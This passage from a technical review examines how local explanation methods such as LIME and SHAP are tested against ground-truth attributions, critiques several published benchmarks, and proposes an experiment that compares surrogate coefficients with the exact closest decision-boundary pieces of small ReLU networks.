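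Rahnama and colleagues tested LIME on linear regression with 20 datasets, and on logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes with 20 others. They used the official LIME package with 5,000 samples and, for the classifiers, explained the log-odds. They mainly measured the rank correlation between the absolute values of LIME's coefficients and those of the true contributions. LIME passed this check on linear regression but often failed it on the other two models.

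The log-odds of a logistic regression are linear too, so the shape of the function can't explain the difference between linear and logistic regression. The difference more likely comes from the data. Of the 20 classification datasets, 14 have categorical features, which Rahnama and colleagues converted into one 0–1 indicator per category. An indicator with the value 0 contributes exactly zero, whatever its weight, but LIME can still give it a large coefficient because switching the category on would change the output. The classification datasets also have up to 58 features, compared with at most 15 for regression, which leaves more room for errors in rank.

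LIME's success on linear regression may depend on its default binning of numerical features, which makes it a poor guide to hyperplanes. Rahnama and colleagues standardised these features, so each has an average of zero. With LIME's default four bins, the coefficient of a feature with weight w is about (4/3) · w · m, where m is the feature's average inside the input's bin. Since m is close to the input's own value, the coefficients are nearly proportional to the contributions, which are w times that value. With binning off, LIME would return the weights themselves, which are correct for the hyperplane but would be marked wrong in this test because it uses the contributions as the correct answers.

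The log-odds of naive Bayes are generally quadratic in each feature, which makes the boundary curved, so no single hyperplane describes it.

The same is true of most models in Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*. Each model is a sum of effects, which are functions of one or more features and can be strongly nonlinear. The models include thousands of synthetic formulas, fitted additive models and sums of small neural networks. The true answer is each effect's contribution to the output. When an effect involves several features, an algorithm groups the features that can't be compared one by one and compares their total contributions. SHAP did better than LIME and the other methods, but all of them began to fail as the number of features and interactions grew. These results are evidence about how well the methods recover contributions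 when features interact, but they don't show how often LIME's direction matches the nearest stretch of a boundary.

### Guidotti's truth at the closest boundary point

An older test uses a true answer that is much closer to the closest separating hyperplane. *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2021) generates synthetic classifiers whose reasons for a decision are known by design. Rahnama and colleagues describe the procedure for tabular data with numerical features as follows. A generator creates a function that can include terms such as sines and cosines, and the function's sign or threshold separates the classes. For each input, the algorithm finds the closest point on the decision boundary and returns the function's derivative there.

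If the classifier being explained is the function that generated the data, the derivative of that function is the counterpart, for a smooth boundary, of the closest hyperplane's normal vector. The match is less certain if the classifier is a separate model trained on the data, because its boundary may run in a different direction from the generating function's.

Rahnama and colleagues criticise this ground truth using the example 2x₀ − x₁, where every input gets the same answer. That is correct because the boundary is a single hyperplane, as in logistic regression. However, they give the answer as (1, −1), and the derivative is (2, −1). These vectors have the same signs but are 18 degrees apart, so a benchmark that returned (1, −1) would penalise a surrogate that recovered the exact direction.

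Carmichael and Scheirer also object that a feature's derivative can be negative while its contribution is positive. For example, the effect x² at x = −1 has a slope of −2 and a contribution of 1. A derivative would therefore be a misleading standard for methods that report contributions. But somebody who wants to cross the boundary needs the derivative to know which way to move.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who include Guidotti, point out that the 2021 test uses rule-based classifiers instead of trained models. The test's definition of truth fits the question about hyperplanes well, but its results don't show how LIME behaves on the many flat pieces of a trained ReLU network.

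### Truth from the rule behind the data

Other tests take the true answer from the process that generated the data and then explain a network trained on those data. Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, did this for three datasets. The smallest has 54 loan applications with three features, and accepts most applicants with a job if

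8(x₁ − 2)² + 3x₂³ − x₃⁴ + 4 ≥ 32,

where the features are codes for employment, credit score and debt ratio. The other two have 504,000 and 2.6 million rows about energy use in transport, divided into seven and ten classes. The networks reached accuracies of 100%, 97% and 82%, and LIME explained only cases that they had classified correctly.

Amiri and colleagues compute the true answer by selecting the data points most similar to the input and fitting the same ridge regression to them that LIME fits to its own samples, not by taking the derivative of the rule. They measure similarity by cosine, which ignores length, so (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3) count as identical. In the main loan test, the fit uses 25 of the 54 applications. The true answer is therefore a linear fit to a broad part of the data, and a surrogate that found the closest hyperplane could differ from it.

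On the loan data, LIME's average score was 0.32 for identifying the second most important feature and 0.18 for getting the full order right. If these are fractions, they are about the same as chance, since a random order of three features would score 0.33 and 0.17. The scores for the larger datasets are hard to interpret because one is 2.88, which can't be a fraction, and another is 0.0008.

A third measure, based on the distance between LIME's coefficients and the true ones, gave 0.47, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three datasets, where higher is better. Amiri and colleagues attribute the rise to sample size, which grew from 25 to 1,000 to 5,000 points. But they rescaled the distances separately for each dataset, so the scores aren't comparable. On the loan data, increasing the sample from 25 to 50 lowered the score to 0.41. The highest score on that data, 0.60, came from only five samples, and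 they found that it was artificial because, with so few points, between a third and a half of the true coefficients for each feature were zero.

A trained model may also differ from the rule that generated its training data, in which case a faithful explanation scores badly. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a neural network whose behaviour disagrees with the importances built into its synthetic training data. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) tests LIME on a random forest trained on three informative features and seven redundant ones. When there was little noise, LIME's top three features matched the forest's own ranking much better than they matched the list of informative features, because the forest relied on redundant ones. A test that used only the list of informative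 features would have wrongly counted this mismatch as LIME's error.

This problem doesn't affect tests where the known answer comes from the model being explained. In Amoukou and Brunel's piecewise example, for instance, LIME explains the formula directly.

### An experiment that would answer the question directly

One search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that measures the angle between a surrogate's coefficients and the exact closest hyperplane of a ReLU network, though it may have missed papers. The 2019 test by Jia, Bailey and colleagues comes close to measuring this angle, but it ignores the sign of the cosine. The fidelity scores of Laugel and colleagues and the gradient gaps of Wang and colleagues don't measure the angle.

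The calculations for the network with the kink and the network with |z₂| are small versions of such an experiment, using hand-built boundaries with two pieces. It isn't known how often trained networks' boundaries behave this way. A direct test could work as follows.

1. **Train small networks.** Use two to ten features and at most about 70 hidden units, with several datasets and random starts. GeoCert needed about five seconds per image for a network of that size, so exact answers for thousands of inputs are affordable.
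2. **Find the exact pieces.** For each input, run GeoCert until it reaches the closest piece at distance t. Then continue the search to 1.5t and record every other piece, with its normal vector. Report inputs whose closest point is a corner separately.
3. **Fit the surrogates.** Draw Gaussian samples around the input at widths from t/4 to 4t, and fit the logit, the probability and the label. Add LIME with its default settings and a surrogate centred on the closest boundary point.
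4. **Measure the angle.** Use the signed cosine with the closest normal, in standardised units, and count sign errors for each feature. Record how often a fit to labels returns only zeros.
5. **Split the results.** Group the inputs by the number of pieces within 1.5t, and by whether the closest piece lies in the input's own activation region.

Scaling the widths to t matters because a fixed width is narrow for one input and wide for another. It also makes it possible to predict which widths will leave too few samples on the other side of the boundary. If the boundary is a single hyperplane, about 114 of 5,000 samples fall on the other side at a width of t/2, about 7 at t/3 and usually none at t/4. Repeating the fits with far more samples would distinguish the noise due to these small counts from the error that other pieces of the boundary cause.

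The angles would be easier to interpret alongside those of two baselines, the gradient at the input and a single linear classifier fitted to the network's labels over the whole dataset. If a narrow fit to the logit has the same angle as the gradient, the surrogate adds nothing for someone with access to the weights. If all of the network's boundary pieces have similar orientations, even the global classifier will have a small angle, and a small angle for LIME would be weak evidence that it can find the closest piece.

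The number of nearby pieces is only a rough guide to difficulty, because ten parallel pieces facing the same way cause less error than one piece with opposite signs. A finer split would use r, the length of the other pieces' weighted sum divided by the closest piece's weight. For a fit to labels, a measured error above arcsin(r) would suggest sampling noise or a mistake in the code. It is not yet known how often r is small for trained networks at sampling widths that still put enough samples across the boundary.
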